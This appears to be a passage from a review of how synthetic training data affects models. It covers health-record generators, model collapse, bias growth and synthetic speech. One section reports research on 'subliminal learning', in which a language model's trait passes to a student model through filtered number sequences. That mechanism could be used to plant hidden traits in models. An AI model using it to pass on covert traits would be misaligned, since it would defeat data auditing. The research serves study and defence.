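The gap is a doubtful measure, however, because the restored option is generated text. Generated text was always wrong in the original training data, so a model that had learned to avoid it might avoid this option too. The drop in accuracy from the original to the rewritten questions is a more direct test, because rewriting removes the cue. Accuracy fell by 0.071 for the model trained on the original data and by 0.066 for the control, again a difference of five questions. This supports Xin's conclusion without depending on the restored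 option.

The evidence is thin. Xin trained only one model of each kind, for 60 steps on at most 480 questions, so nobody knows how much the results vary from run to run. Neither model got more than 30% of the original questions right, and both did worse than guessing on the rewritten ones. Models that have hardly learned the task have had little chance to learn a shortcut. An obvious artefact would probably have had an effect even in a short run, since models tend to learn easy cues first, but a faint one might take much longer to learn.

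### Traces without much harm

Models can also pick up clear traces of a generator and still predict well. In *Synthetic Artifact Auditing*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether an outsider can tell from a finished model that it was trained on generated text. They trained classifiers to detect spam, recognise the sentiment of film reviews and identify the topic of news articles. Some classifiers learned only from real text, and others from text that four language models, including GPT-4, had written in whole or in part.

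Wu and colleagues tested whether an outsider could tell if a classifier had been trained on generated text. Such classifiers tend to be more confident about generated texts, so the outsider gave each classifier 200 of them, averaged the probability it assigned to the correct label, and compared this average with those of 20 reference classifiers. This method was 86.8% accurate, where guessing gives 50%. For models that summarise news articles, comparing their summaries of real articles with the original summaries gave 88.0% accuracy.

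The classifiers in these experiments learned an exaggerated version of each class. A language model prompted for a negative review tends to write a plainly negative one, so generated reviews fall into clearer groups than real reviews do. Every class contained generated text, so whether a text was generated did not determine its label.

This did little harm to the classifiers' predictions, which were about as accurate on real text as those of classifiers trained on real text. Wu and colleagues adjusted their prompts to achieve this, however, so other generated datasets may do worse. The outsider's test also worked less well with real texts as the input. Its accuracy was 93% for classifiers trained only on generated text, but 68% when the training data also contained real text. Classifiers trained on both behaved almost normally on real text and showed the generator's trace mainly on generated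 text.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A generator can even pass on a trait that has no visible connection with the records. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love cats and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. A program discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. A second model, the student, trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers, which do not include the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before training.

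Unlike in the hospital example, where an artefact competes with the real signs of a disease, the student's task here is to reproduce the teacher's numbers. Its training therefore rewards learning the artefacts, and it acquires the trait as a side effect.

The effect is much stronger when the teacher and student share the same starting weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that shared weights are essential, because the trait changes the teacher's numbers in an arbitrary way that only a model with the same internal structure can trace back to the trait. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that they are not essential. They trained students from Pythia, a family of small language models, and counted how many preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any student in a control group did.

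| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |

The trait sometimes passed between unrelated models, more often than chance would explain, but the typical gain was tiny. The strongest transfers between different models often came after long training that also made the student worse at ordinary language.

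To find what carries the trait, Tang and colleagues also replaced every number in a set of sequences with one drawn at random, matching only how often the teacher began its answers with each number. These sequences still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. So in Pythia, wrong frequencies of single numbers were enough to pass on much of the trait. Earlier researchers found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect in larger chat models, so order probably matters more there.

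The effect also depends on the training method. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a technique that freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on whose size is set by its *rank*. The effect was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. Before training, one student named wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training, it did so in 50.4% when the test used the same opening instruction as the training, and in 12.9% when the test had no such instruction.

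Nief and colleagues regard subliminal learning as a fragile by-product of LoRA. Tang and colleagues dispute this because they observed subliminal learning in a Pythia model after training all its weights. Both results may hold for the models tested, since the Pythia model has 160 million parameters and Nief and colleagues' main model has about 7 billion. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes another explanation, that the student learns a fixed shift in its internal activations that reproduces the effect of the teacher's instruction.

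For synthetic health records, the risk would be greatest when a language model writes patient histories and a copy of the same model trains on them. The copy might pick up a trait from the first model even if every explicit mention of that trait were removed from the histories. But these experiments tested simple preferences, mostly for animals, which are very different from a tendency to underestimate someone's risk of kidney disease.

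## How much do predictions suffer when models trained on synthetic health records meet real patients?

Models trained on synthetic health records usually rank real patients less well than models trained on real records. In published comparisons, the loss in AUROC ranges from less than 0.01 to about 0.4, and occasionally the models trained on synthetic records do better. Two studies that generated whole disease histories from data on hundreds of thousands of real people both found a loss of about 0.03.

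### A million people with diabetes

The Andalusian study by Ortuño and colleagues is the larger of the two. They started with 1,062,550 people with type 1 or type 2 diabetes and kept the 908,673 whose sex was recorded correctly and who were first diagnosed as adults between 2003 and 2022. Each history gives the person's sex and a sequence of visits, with their age and diagnoses at each one. The diagnoses cover diabetes and 80 other conditions. The histories contain no drugs or laboratory results, which probably limits how well any model can predict kidney disease from them.

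Ortuño and colleagues generated synthetic histories with a dual adversarial autoencoder. Like a variational autoencoder, it compresses and rebuilds each history, in this case with a recurrent network. It also uses adversarial training twice, with networks competing as in a GAN. The first use pushes the compressed histories towards a simple known distribution, so that the model can later generate new histories from random numbers. The second pushes the rebuilt sequences to resemble real ones. The researchers added noise during training for privacy, and each run took about 87 hours on one graphics processor.

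The study held out 20% of the real patients, about 180,000 people, for testing. It fitted the generator five times to the same training patients, changing only the random starting point, and also to five different splits of the real data. Each run generated 800,000 synthetic patients. Comparing the runs shows how much the results depend on chance, which a study with a single synthetic dataset can't do.

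The cleaning program discarded an average of 12.4% of the synthetic patients before they were used. Every real patient in the source data had diabetes, but 7.8% of the synthetic patients did not, and 1.9% had no recorded sex. The program also removed empty visits, kept only the first record of each chronic disease, and filled in missing ages by averaging the visits before and after. About 700,000 patients remained per run. The published scores therefore reflect the generator and the cleaning program together. Cleaning removes visible faults, such as a missing diagnosis, but it keeps a patient who develops diabetes ten years too early, because that record looks valid.

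### Predicting kidney disease

Ortuño and colleagues used two kinds of model to predict, from a patient's history up to the diabetes diagnosis, whether chronic kidney disease would follow. One was an explainable boosting machine, a static model that adds up separate contributions from each predictor and ignores the order of visits. The other was an LSTM, which reads the diagnoses in order.

They report an overall AUROC of 0.73 for training on real records and 0.70 for training on synthetic ones, but do not name the model. It is probably the static one, because the same passage then discusses the ranking of predictors, which they calculated for that model. The LSTM, whose results they report by year of diabetes diagnosis, also did slightly worse when trained on synthetic records. The gap was smaller for patients diagnosed more recently, whose records are more complete.

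Ortuño and colleagues consider the loss acceptable because it is 4.1% of the original score, within the 5% limit that other researchers have suggested. That percentage understates the loss, because the model trained on real records scores only 0.23 above guessing, and synthetic training removes 13% of that advantage. The loss is still modest, at about three more wrongly ranked pairs of patients in every hundred.

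Adding synthetic patients to the real ones made no difference to the static model, so Ortuño and colleagues did not try it with the LSTM. They attribute the result to saturation, meaning that a model trained on more than 700,000 real patients has very little random error left for extra records to reduce.

Ortuño and colleagues also compared which predictors each model relied on most, using a rank correlation that gives more weight to the top of the list. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation had a median above 0.95 between models trained on different samples of the same dataset, and was 0.71 to 0.75 between models trained on real and synthetic data. They take this as a sign that the synthetic data preserved the clinical relationships. It did so roughly, but switching to synthetic data changed the ranking far more than switching to another sample of real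 patients.

Of all the conditions, chronic kidney disease differed most between real and synthetic patients. Ortuño and colleagues suspect this is because the histories end at this diagnosis, so errors made earlier in the sequence add up there. The mismatch affects the predicted risks more than the AUROC. Suppose 20% of real patients but 28% of synthetic ones develop kidney disease, and the synthetic data are otherwise accurate. By the odds formula given earlier, a patient with a true risk of 10% would get a prediction of about 15%.

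### Errors that the AUROC did not show

The synthetic populations usually contained too many women. To test whether diagnoses also differed realistically between the sexes, Ortuño and colleagues trained models to predict a patient's sex from the other data. Models trained on synthetic patients and tested on real ones had an AUROC of roughly 0.65 to 0.80, while those trained on real patients and tested on synthetic ones scored 0.60 to 0.72. Ortuño and colleagues conclude that the generator may exaggerate the differences between men and women. The scores fit the opposite conclusion at least as well, because the synthetic patients were harder to classify, as they would be if the generator had blurred the differences.

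Across runs, common conditions such as high blood pressure and retinopathy shifted towards women when the whole population did. Rare ones, such as autism, tended to shift the other way. Strongly sex-specific diseases, including prostate and cervical cancer, stayed fairly close to the real data. A condition's prevalence predicted these errors better than how unequally it affects men and women.

Errors in a condition's frequency were much larger when fewer than 5% of real patients had it. Leaving out the conditions below this threshold raised the correlation between real and synthetic frequencies only slightly, from 0.989 to 0.994, but reduced the root-mean-square relative error from 65% to 46%. So some frequencies were badly wrong even among the common conditions, although a few large errors can dominate this kind of average. For some pairs of rare conditions, the generator produced a correlation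 with the wrong sign.

The sharpest test examined how diagnoses differ between the sexes over the lifespan. In the real data, women receive slightly more diagnoses per person than men in early adulthood, men receive more from about 45 to 65, and women receive clearly more in later life. Ortuño and colleagues calculated this difference for each five-year age band and compared the resulting curves using dynamic time warping. This method stretches or compresses the age axis to align two curves before measuring the distance between them, so a pattern that appears slightly late adds little to the distance.

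Curves from different splits of the real data were about 0.01 apart, while the five synthetic populations made from the same real patients were 0.25, 0.30, 0.37, 0.63 and 0.64 away from the real curve. The one at 0.64, which had erratic swings with no clinical explanation, was the run mentioned earlier that best preserved associations between pairs of variables, with a score of 0.971 out of 1. The closest population scored 0.970 on pairs, and the one at 0.63 had the lowest score, 0.961. The pair score was nearly useless for choosing between the populations, since all five scored within 0.01 of each other. The populations with the best and worst pair scores were also about equally far from the real curve, so these results don't support Ortuño and colleagues' suggestion that preserving pairs and matching the curve over the lifespan may compete.

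None of this visibly affected the prediction of kidney disease. Models trained on the five populations had similar AUROCs, so the erratic population was about as good for this purpose as the faithful one. But a researcher using the erratic population to study when women overtake men in illness would have reached wrong conclusions.

### Delphi-2M learns from its own output

The other large test used Delphi-2M, the transformer that both predicts diseases and generates histories. In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) trained it on 402,799 UK Biobank participants and kept 100,639 others for validation. It has 2.2 million parameters, which is very small for a transformer.

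Unlike a language model, Delphi-2M has to predict when the next event happens as well as what it is. For each person it calculates a rate λ for every one of more than 1,000 possible events, including death. If the rates stay constant until something happens, then

chance that the next event is j = λⱼ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)

average time until the next event = 1 / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)

If only two diseases were possible, with rates of 0.03 and 0.01 per year, the next diagnosis would come after 25 years on average and would have a 75% chance of being the more common disease. A person's risks change a lot over 25 years, so constant rates would be a poor assumption. Shmatko and colleagues therefore inserted "no event" markers into the training histories, on average once every five years, so that the model recalculates the rates more often.

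The program generates a history by drawing a random waiting time for every disease, adding the earliest event to the history and calculating new rates. Shmatko and colleagues generated complete lives this way, starting at birth with only a randomly assigned sex. The synthetic lives reproduced how often diseases occur at each age in men and women, and the synthetic people were no more similar to the training participants than the validation participants were.

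They then trained a new copy of the model on synthetic histories alone and tested it on the real validation participants. Its AUROC, averaged over 1,334 combinations of disease and sex, was 0.74. They describe this as three percentage points below the original, but they put the original at about 0.76, so the difference may be nearer two points. Each AUROC compares people only with others of the same sex and a similar age. This is a stricter test than an ordinary AUROC, which a model can raise by ranking older people as more likely to be ill.

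Replacing every real training history with a synthetic one caused a small loss in performance, about the same as applying the original model to another country's records. When Shmatko and colleagues tested the original model on 1.93 million Danes without retraining it, the average AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.69 in a matching test on UK participants.

The set-up favoured the synthetic data, however, because the new model had the same design as the generator and so could in principle represent everything the generator had learned. A different kind of model might rely on patterns that Delphi-2M had never captured. The comparison also used only AUROC, so it didn't test calibration. Shmatko and colleagues found that the original model's predicted rates closely matched the observed ones, but that doesn't establish that the new model's rates do too.

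### What Delphi-2M inherits from the UK Biobank

Some errors in Delphi-2M's histories come from the real data. The UK Biobank recruited volunteers who were mostly between 40 and 70, and all of them were alive when they joined, so Shmatko and colleagues found far fewer deaths before recruitment age than in national statistics. The same selection lowers the recorded rates of diseases that often kill, such as cancers. The participants were also whiter, wealthier and better educated than the British population. Few had been followed past the age of 80, so the model is unreliable beyond that age.

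A less obvious bias comes from missing records. The Biobank combines hospital data, family doctors' records, registries and questionnaires, but not every source is available for every participant, and Delphi-2M learned this pattern. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, it predicted rates ten times higher on average for people who already had another hospital record. For septicaemia, a dangerous blood infection diagnosed in hospital in 93% of cases, the predicted rate was eight times higher. Part of that difference is real, because people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker, but Shmatko and colleagues think part of it only reflects whose hospital data the Biobank had.

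A generator that learns this pattern reproduces it in its synthetic histories, and testing on other Biobank participants will not reveal the error. But if a clinic's software had no access to a patient's hospital records, a model trained on these histories would underestimate that patient's risk of septicaemia.

### The same generators on different tasks

The losses in both large studies are either averages or results for one disease, and other comparisons show how much the loss depends on the task. In *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data*, Pilgram, El Kababji and colleagues ran seven generators on twelve large health datasets. They made 6,354 versions of these datasets with different sets of columns, took 10,000 records from each version as source data, and tested on 10,000 other real records. Every table had one row per person, so the study did not test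 the effects of the order or timing of events.

For every dataset they trained two kinds of classifier, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. The table shows the median AUROC on real patients for six of the datasets.

| Dataset | Trees, real data | Trees, synthetic data | Neural network, real data | Neural network, synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Births in Ontario | 0.923 | 0.906 | 0.896 | 0.864 |
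| Hospital stays in California | 0.810 | 0.666 | 0.854 | 0.824 |
| Covid-19 cases in Canada | 0.957 | 0.771 | 0.931 | 0.740 |
| Hospital stays in Texas | 0.810 | 0.747 | 0.813 | 0.788 |
| Intensive care (MIMIC-III) | 0.654 | 0.561 | 0.534 | 0.527 |
| Online Covid-19 survey | 0.730 | 0.676 | 0.681 | 0.683 |

With the trees, the median loss ranged from 0.016 for births to 0.187 for Covid-19 cases, although the generators and the number of source records were the same. The choice of classifier mattered almost as much. On the California data, the loss was 0.144 for the trees and only 0.030 for the neural network. This is probably because the trees picked up fine details that the generators got wrong, while the network, with 16 units in each hidden layer, learned only broad patterns.

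Synthetic training data may lower a model's score only slightly because the model learns little even from real data. On the intensive-care data, the neural network's score fell by only 0.007, but it had learned almost nothing from the real records, scoring just 0.534 when trained on them.

### Records of people who don't exist

Pilgram and colleagues mainly aimed to measure the effect of "hallucinations", which they defined as synthetic records with no exact match in the real population. Such records made up 99.1% of the median synthetic dataset, and their share rose with the number and variety of the columns.

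Unmatched synthetic records barely affected predictions. In most combinations of generator and classifier, their share had no significant effect on the AUROC. The largest significant effect was a loss of 0.0002 for each percentage point, which would come to 0.02 if the share rose from 0% to 100%. This analysis used only 8,766 of the 44,478 trained generators, because in most datasets nearly every synthetic record was unmatched, leaving too little variation to study.

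The result is less surprising than it sounds, because the definition covers not only errors, such as a woman with prostate cancer, but also any plausible patient who isn't in the database. For example, a table with 30 independent, evenly split yes-or-no columns has about a billion possible records, so a new real patient would have roughly a 0.1% chance of matching anyone in a population of a million. By this definition, about 99.9% of new real patients would be hallucinations.

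Pilgram and colleagues suggest that most of the unmatched records combined values of columns that have little to do with the outcome. This agrees with the formula for bias, which depends on the risk given a patient's history. A wrong postcode next to the right diagnoses leaves that risk unchanged if the outcome doesn't depend on the postcode. The study is therefore good evidence that unfamiliar records are harmless in themselves. However, the same tables show losses of up to 0.19 from synthetic training, which must come from distortions that the share of unmatched records doesn't measure. The study also does not isolate the effect of truly impossible patients.

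### How much real data there is to replace

In *Synthetically Generated Data Are Useful for Clinical Tasks*, a conference abstract from November 2026, Nestor, Yang and colleagues report a case in which synthetic records were better training data than real ones. They first trained a language model on the records of 364,627 hospital patients in Boston from MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III. They then trained it further on the records of 1,949 cancer patients in British Columbia and used it to generate 20,000 synthetic records. Finally, they trained classifiers on either the real or the synthetic records to predict two outcomes.

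| Outcome | Real records | Synthetic records |
|---|---|---|
| Survival for more than a year | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Progression of the cancer after the first line of treatment | 0.61 | 0.65 |

Training on the synthetic records instead of the real ones halved the advantage over guessing for survival and slightly increased it for progression. The large random error of a classifier trained on fewer than 2,000 real patients may help explain the increase. The generator had also learned from hundreds of thousands of other patients, so its records may have carried information about illness in general that the 1,949 real ones did not contain. For the diabetes patients in Andalusia, by contrast, the generator had learned only from patients whose records the static model could also learn from directly.

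Chance may also have affected these results, and the abstract gives no margins of error. If the test set contained about 400 patients, half of them with the outcome, each AUROC would have a typical error of nearly 0.03. Chance could then easily explain a gain of 0.04 but not a loss of 0.12. Nestor and colleagues conclude that their method produces reliable models of clinical outcomes, which is hard to accept for AUROCs of 0.61 and 0.65. They also found that the synthetic records became less realistic before they became more varied, so the progression result, if it holds, came from records that did not look much like real ones.

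Papers on earlier generators also claimed that synthetic patients improve predictions. In 2020, *EVA* described experiments on more than 250,000 patients with over 13 million visits. Models trained on its synthetic histories performed about as well as models trained on real ones, and adding synthetic histories to real data improved the best competing result by up to 8%. The measure was top-20 recall, the share of a patient's actual codes that appear among the model's 20 most likely predictions.

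Later evidence is less favourable. In the comparison by Theodorou and colleagues described earlier, classifiers trained on EVA's output did no better than chance. The results may disagree because the tasks differ. A model can reach a good top-20 recall by predicting the most common codes, but distinguishing patients with a disease from those without it requires combinations of codes, which EVA reproduced badly.

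The best evidence on adding synthetic records to plentiful real ones comes from Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), who had no generator of their own to promote. In *Generating Synthetic Electronic Health Record Data*, they fitted or ran seven published generators and two simple baselines on MIMIC-III. They reduced each patient to an undated list of every diagnosis that had occurred and trained classifiers to predict one diagnosis from the others. The table shows the change in AUROC compared with training on real records.

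| Source of training records | Synthetic only, tested on MIMIC-III | Synthetic only, tested on MIMIC-IV | Synthetic added to real, tested on MIMIC-III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real MIMIC-III records, resampled | +0.007 | −0.066 | +0.008 |
| MedGAN | −0.063 | −0.076 | −0.003 |
| CorGAN | −0.078 | −0.131 | −0.020 |
| PromptEHR | −0.081 | −0.117 | −0.014 |
| Variational autoencoder | −0.086 | −0.123 | −0.010 |
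| Synthea | −0.149 | −0.127 | −0.004 |
| EHRDiff (diffusion model) | −0.178 | −0.218 | −0.029 |
| Plasmode (rule-based) | −0.268 | −0.218 | +0.0003 |
| Each diagnosis drawn independently | −0.287 | −0.254 | −0.014 |

Adding synthetic records to real ones lowered the AUROC slightly for every generator except Plasmode, which raised it negligibly. Even records with independently drawn diagnoses, which contain no useful information about which diseases occur together, lowered it by only 0.014. If a classifier has enough real patients to train on, adding many poor synthetic records apparently does little harm, at least to how well it ranks patients.

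When the test patients came from MIMIC-IV, which covers later years and includes emergency patients, models trained on resampled real records from MIMIC-III did 0.066 worse than models trained on real records from MIMIC-IV. Models trained on MedGAN's output did only 0.010 worse still. Most of MedGAN's apparent 0.076 loss on MIMIC-IV therefore comes from using older data from a different mix of patients, and sharing the real MIMIC-III records instead would not have avoided it.

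PromptEHR and Synthea generate visits in order, but flattening their output removes whatever they got right about timing. The benchmark therefore tests them on a task better suited to generators that don't produce visits in order.

### Rare outcomes and the choice of score

AUROC also hides losses when the outcome is rare. Shu, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Conditioned Completion and Synthesis of Electronic Health Records*, compared their generator, EHRDiB, with eight others using 245,130 hospital visits from MIMIC-IV and 936,471 visits from Duke Health in North Carolina. Each record described one visit, and boosted trees predicted ten diagnoses, each of which applied to between 0.5% and 3.5% of MIMIC-IV visits.

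Shu and colleagues scored the classifiers by AUROC and by AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve. Recall is the share of true cases that the model flags, and precision is the share of flagged patients who are true cases. AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall. The table shows, for six of the generators, how much each score fell when the classifiers trained on synthetic instead of real visits. They also prepared the Duke data in two ways, with measurements either left as numbers or grouped into categories.

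| Generator | MIMIC-IV, AUROC loss | MIMIC-IV, AUPRC loss | Duke with numbers, AUROC loss | Duke with categories, AUROC loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRDiB | 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| EMR-WGAN | 0.012 | 0.084 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| ScoEHR | 0.029 | 0.159 | 0.155 | 0.004 |
| TabDiff | 0.041 | 0.259 | 0.376 | 0.414 |
| medGAN | 0.144 | 0.441 | 0.102 | 0.105 |
| TabSyn | 0.172 | 0.426 | 0.397 | 0.386 |

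EHRDiB loses almost no AUROC on MIMIC-IV, but its loss of AUPRC is eleven times larger. This can happen when a disease is rare. If 100 of 10,000 patients have the disease and a model flags 80 of them along with 99 healthy people, 45% of its alarms are correct. If the number of false alarms doubles to 198, only 29% are correct, which is a serious decline for a doctor following up the alarms. AUROC barely changes, because the share of healthy people flagged rises only from 1% to 2%.

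The generators' results also depended heavily on details of the data, so rankings from one benchmark are a poor guide to another dataset or task. ScoEHR, a diffusion model, was among the best on the Duke visits with categories but lost 0.155 on the same visits with numbers. MedGAN was the best of the published generators in the comparison by Chen and colleagues but one of the worst on MIMIC-IV here.

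Reproducing the frequencies of single variables well did not guarantee good predictions in this comparison either. On MIMIC-IV, TabDiff's error in the distributions of single variables was about 22 times smaller than EMR-WGAN's, but models trained on its data lost more than three times as much AUROC.

EHRDiB leads the other generators but leaks more about the patients in its source data. It generates each synthetic visit from a randomly chosen part of a real one, which Shu and colleagues call the evidence. This probably helps it preserve the relationships a classifier needs. On MIMIC-IV, an attack that guesses whether a person was in the source data had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.54 against EHRDiB, compared with at most 0.51 for the other generators. As the average share of evidence rose from 20% to 50%, the attack's score rose from 0.516 to 0.598, while the predictions did not improve steadily.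 Even with the least evidence, EHRDiB's losses on the ten diagnoses stayed below those of all eight competitors.

### A good score and a wrong risk

Classifiers trained on synthetic records can also score respectably while getting individual risks badly wrong. Chen and colleagues estimated how strongly pairs of conditions are associated in each dataset. In the real MIMIC-III records, the odds of having cancer are 2.4 times as high for obese patients as for other patients. In MedGAN's records, which produced the best classifiers among the seven generators, they are 38 times as high. The variational autoencoder generated no obese patients without cancer. For diabetes and high blood pressure, the real odds ratio is 3.4 and Synthea's is 36.

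If 20% of patients who are not obese had cancer, the share among obese patients would be 37% with the real odds ratio and 90% with MedGAN's. A classifier that also uses a patient's other diagnoses would usually have a smaller error. But a model that relied heavily on obesity would greatly overestimate obese patients' risk, and the benchmark's summary score does not show this error.

Jiang and colleagues found another sign that MedGAN's records are less realistic than their code frequencies suggest. A random forest could tell MedGAN's records from real ones with about 97% accuracy, while an LSTM could tell the three sequence generators' records from real ones with about 82 to 84% accuracy. These figures are only roughly comparable because the detectors differ.

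Chen and colleagues' benchmark also covers rare conditions poorly, because they grouped the diagnosis codes into broader categories and kept only the 1,773 that occurred in more than 50 patients. Generators reproduce the rarest codes worst, so the benchmark probably understates how much predictions would suffer for patients with unusual diagnoses.

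## Does the same happen with text, speech, time series and genomes?

Synthetic data can harm predictions in other fields too, and the damage varies even more than in health records. Speech recognisers trained on synthetic voices can make more than three times as many mistakes on real calls as recognisers trained on real speech. But some forecasting models trained only on simulated series predict real series about as well as models trained on real data.

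### Text that trains the next model

Text generated by one language model can become training data for the next. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when this repeats over many generations and called the result *model collapse*. The models first lose rare words and facts. Later their output narrows until it has little in common with the original text.

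Chance alone can make rare words disappear. Suppose a word occurs once in a corpus of 30,000 words, and a model that has learned every frequency perfectly generates a new corpus of the same size. The chance that the word is missing is (1 − 1/30,000)^30,000, or 37%. A model trained only on the new corpus cannot generate a word that is missing from it. If each model trains only on the previous model's corpus, 86% of the words that started with one occurrence are gone after 12 generations, and the survivors occur about seven times each on average. This happens even though no generation favours common words over rare ones.

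Shumailov and colleagues ran the experiment with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They measured *perplexity*, the number of equally likely words that would leave a model as uncertain about the next word, so lower is better. Training on Wikipedia articles cut the model's perplexity on real text from 115 to 34. When later generations of the model trained only on generated text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. The models generated text by beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so probably drops rare words faster than random sampling would.

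Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, tested how much of the loss of rare words is due to chance. The main experiment used a model that predicts each word mostly from the two before it. The model learned from 30,000 words and punctuation marks of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and generated a corpus of the same size to train the next model, and so on for 12 generations. Le counted every word outside the 1,000 most common as rare. By the end, the corpus contained 20% as many rare words as at the start, and perplexity on Darwin's text was 7.7 times higher. A calculation that used only word frequencies and random sampling predicted the share of rare words to within 3 percentage points at every generation, so chance explains nearly all of their loss in this simple model.

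Chance explains the results for OPT-125m less well. After ten generations of training on its own output, the model's perplexity had risen from 47 to 102, but the corpus still had 59% of its rare words, compared with the 33% that the calculation predicted. Le attributes this to every generation starting again from the same pretrained model, which had already learned many of these words elsewhere.

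### Replacing old data or keeping it

Collapse in these experiments depends on discarding the earlier data. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) argues that this assumption, common to many prominent studies, is unrealistic. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) proved for linear models that the error stays bounded if each generation trains on the real data plus all the synthetic data so far.

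In *Collapse or Thrive*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of replacing and accumulating data in several other settings. In the simplest, a program fits a bell curve to some data points, draws the same number of new points from the curve and repeats.

Suppose the points are the blood pressures of 100 patients, with a standard deviation of 20. The first estimate of the average is typically off by 20/√100, or 2 points. If each generation learns only from the last 100 synthetic patients, every round adds a new error of about this size, and after 100 rounds the estimate is typically off by 20 points. If the data accumulate, the second batch makes up half of the pool, the third batch a third, and so on. The sampling error in batch t therefore moves the pooled average by only 1/t of its size. With n patients per batch and a standard deviation of σ, the expected squared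 error approaches

(σ² / n) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = (σ² / n) × π²/6

This sum is 1.64 times the squared error of the first estimate, so the typical error levels off at 2.6 points no matter how many rounds follow. The sum leaves out a small loss of variance, which Kazdan and colleagues' exact formula includes. With 100 data points per round, the variance settles at 98% of its original value on average, and with 10 it settles at 84%.

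Kazdan and colleagues found the same contrast when they fine-tuned three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 language model on about 12,500 instruction-following examples. The loss on real test data kept rising when each generation's synthetic data replaced the earlier data, and stayed stable when it was added to the earlier data. Accumulating data takes more computing power with every generation, so they also tried training on a fixed number of examples drawn from the growing pool. The resulting losses were between those of the other two methods and levelled off in most settings.

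Stable performance can still be worse than the original. Here are three of Le's conditions for the model trained on Darwin:

| Training data for each new generation | Rare words in the corpus, compared with the start | Perplexity, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| Only text from the previous model | 20% | 7.7 times higher |
| 30% new human text, the rest generated | 75% | 1.6 times higher |
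| All earlier data, real and generated | 100% | 1.3 times higher |

Accumulation keeps all the rare words because the original text stays in the training set, but the model still became somewhat worse at predicting Darwin's text.

Whether generated text helps depends on how much real text there is. Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned a Gemma model on different mixtures of real and generated text and found that adding about 1,000 generated examples reduced the loss when there were 1,024 real examples or fewer. With more real examples, adding generated ones almost always increased the loss. The generator had learned from the real dataset, so some of the gain for small datasets may have come from information in real examples that the small mixtures left out.

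Generated text also goes out of date. Le describes this with a formula for the share of facts that a long line of models ends up knowing:

q = φ / [1 − (1 − φ) σ (1 − u)]

Here φ is the chance that new human text supplies a fact, σ (no longer the standard deviation) is the chance that copying preserves it, and u is the chance that the fact changes between generations. If φ is 0.3 and σ is 0.9, the models have 81% of the facts right if the facts never change, and 69% if a tenth of them change each generation. Le tested this with 2,000 invented facts. As the facts changed faster, accuracy fell and outdated answers became more common. For facts of middle and low frequency, the theory predicted both to within 3 percentage points on average, using values of φ and σ measured when nothing changed. Synthetic patient records would presumably become outdated in the same way when treatments or coding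 rules change.

### Stereotypes that grow with each round

Repeatedly training a model on its own output can strengthen a bias as well as remove rare words. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on 27,752 biographies of people in 28 professions. They then had the model continue the openings of real biographies, trained it on the results, and repeated this for five rounds.

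After each round, the researchers gave the model new human-written biographies and asked it to choose between the right profession and a similar one, such as nurse and physician. To measure the gender gap, they took the difference between the shares of men and women classified correctly in each profession, then averaged the squared differences. The gap was 13.2 after training on human text, 15.8 after one synthetic round and 19.4 after five. The model became relatively better at recognising women as nurses and men as professors, so existing associations grew stronger.

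Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before other signs of collapse appear. That holds for the first round, when the model's score on a general knowledge test barely moved (42.1% to 42.0%), but by the fifth round the score had dropped to 32.1%. The model's perplexity improved throughout, from 16.1 to 10.6, but the researchers measured it on each round's own training text. The improvement therefore shows that generated biographies are easier to predict, not how well the model predicts human ones.

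In a version where the model read three real examples before writing new biographies, the gap peaked at 18.8 in the second round and fell back to 13.5 by the fifth. The model is also very small. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) compared models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and found that the larger ones tolerated about twice the share of synthetic text for the same loss of performance.

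### Recognisers trained on synthetic voices

The usual score for speech recognition is the *word error rate*, which is the number of words that the program gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. Kumar, Labrak and colleagues (2026), in *When Synthetic Speech Is All You Have*, adapted a recogniser to telephone calls between a company's agents and its banking customers. They had 54 hours of real calls with transcripts, and they used a speech generator to read the same transcripts aloud in voices matched to the callers' gender and race, with simulated room echo. The two training sets therefore contained the same words and differed only in sound.

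| Training | Word error rate on real calls | Words added | Words left out | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read speech only (the starting point) | 66.4% | 42.2 | 5.7 | 18.6 |
| Plus real calls | 10.3% | 3.0 | 2.1 | 5.2 |
| Plus synthetic calls | 36.7% | 24.8 | 2.6 | 9.4 |
| Plus synthetic calls, scored on whole transcripts | 22.1% | 8.4 | 5.2 | 8.6 |

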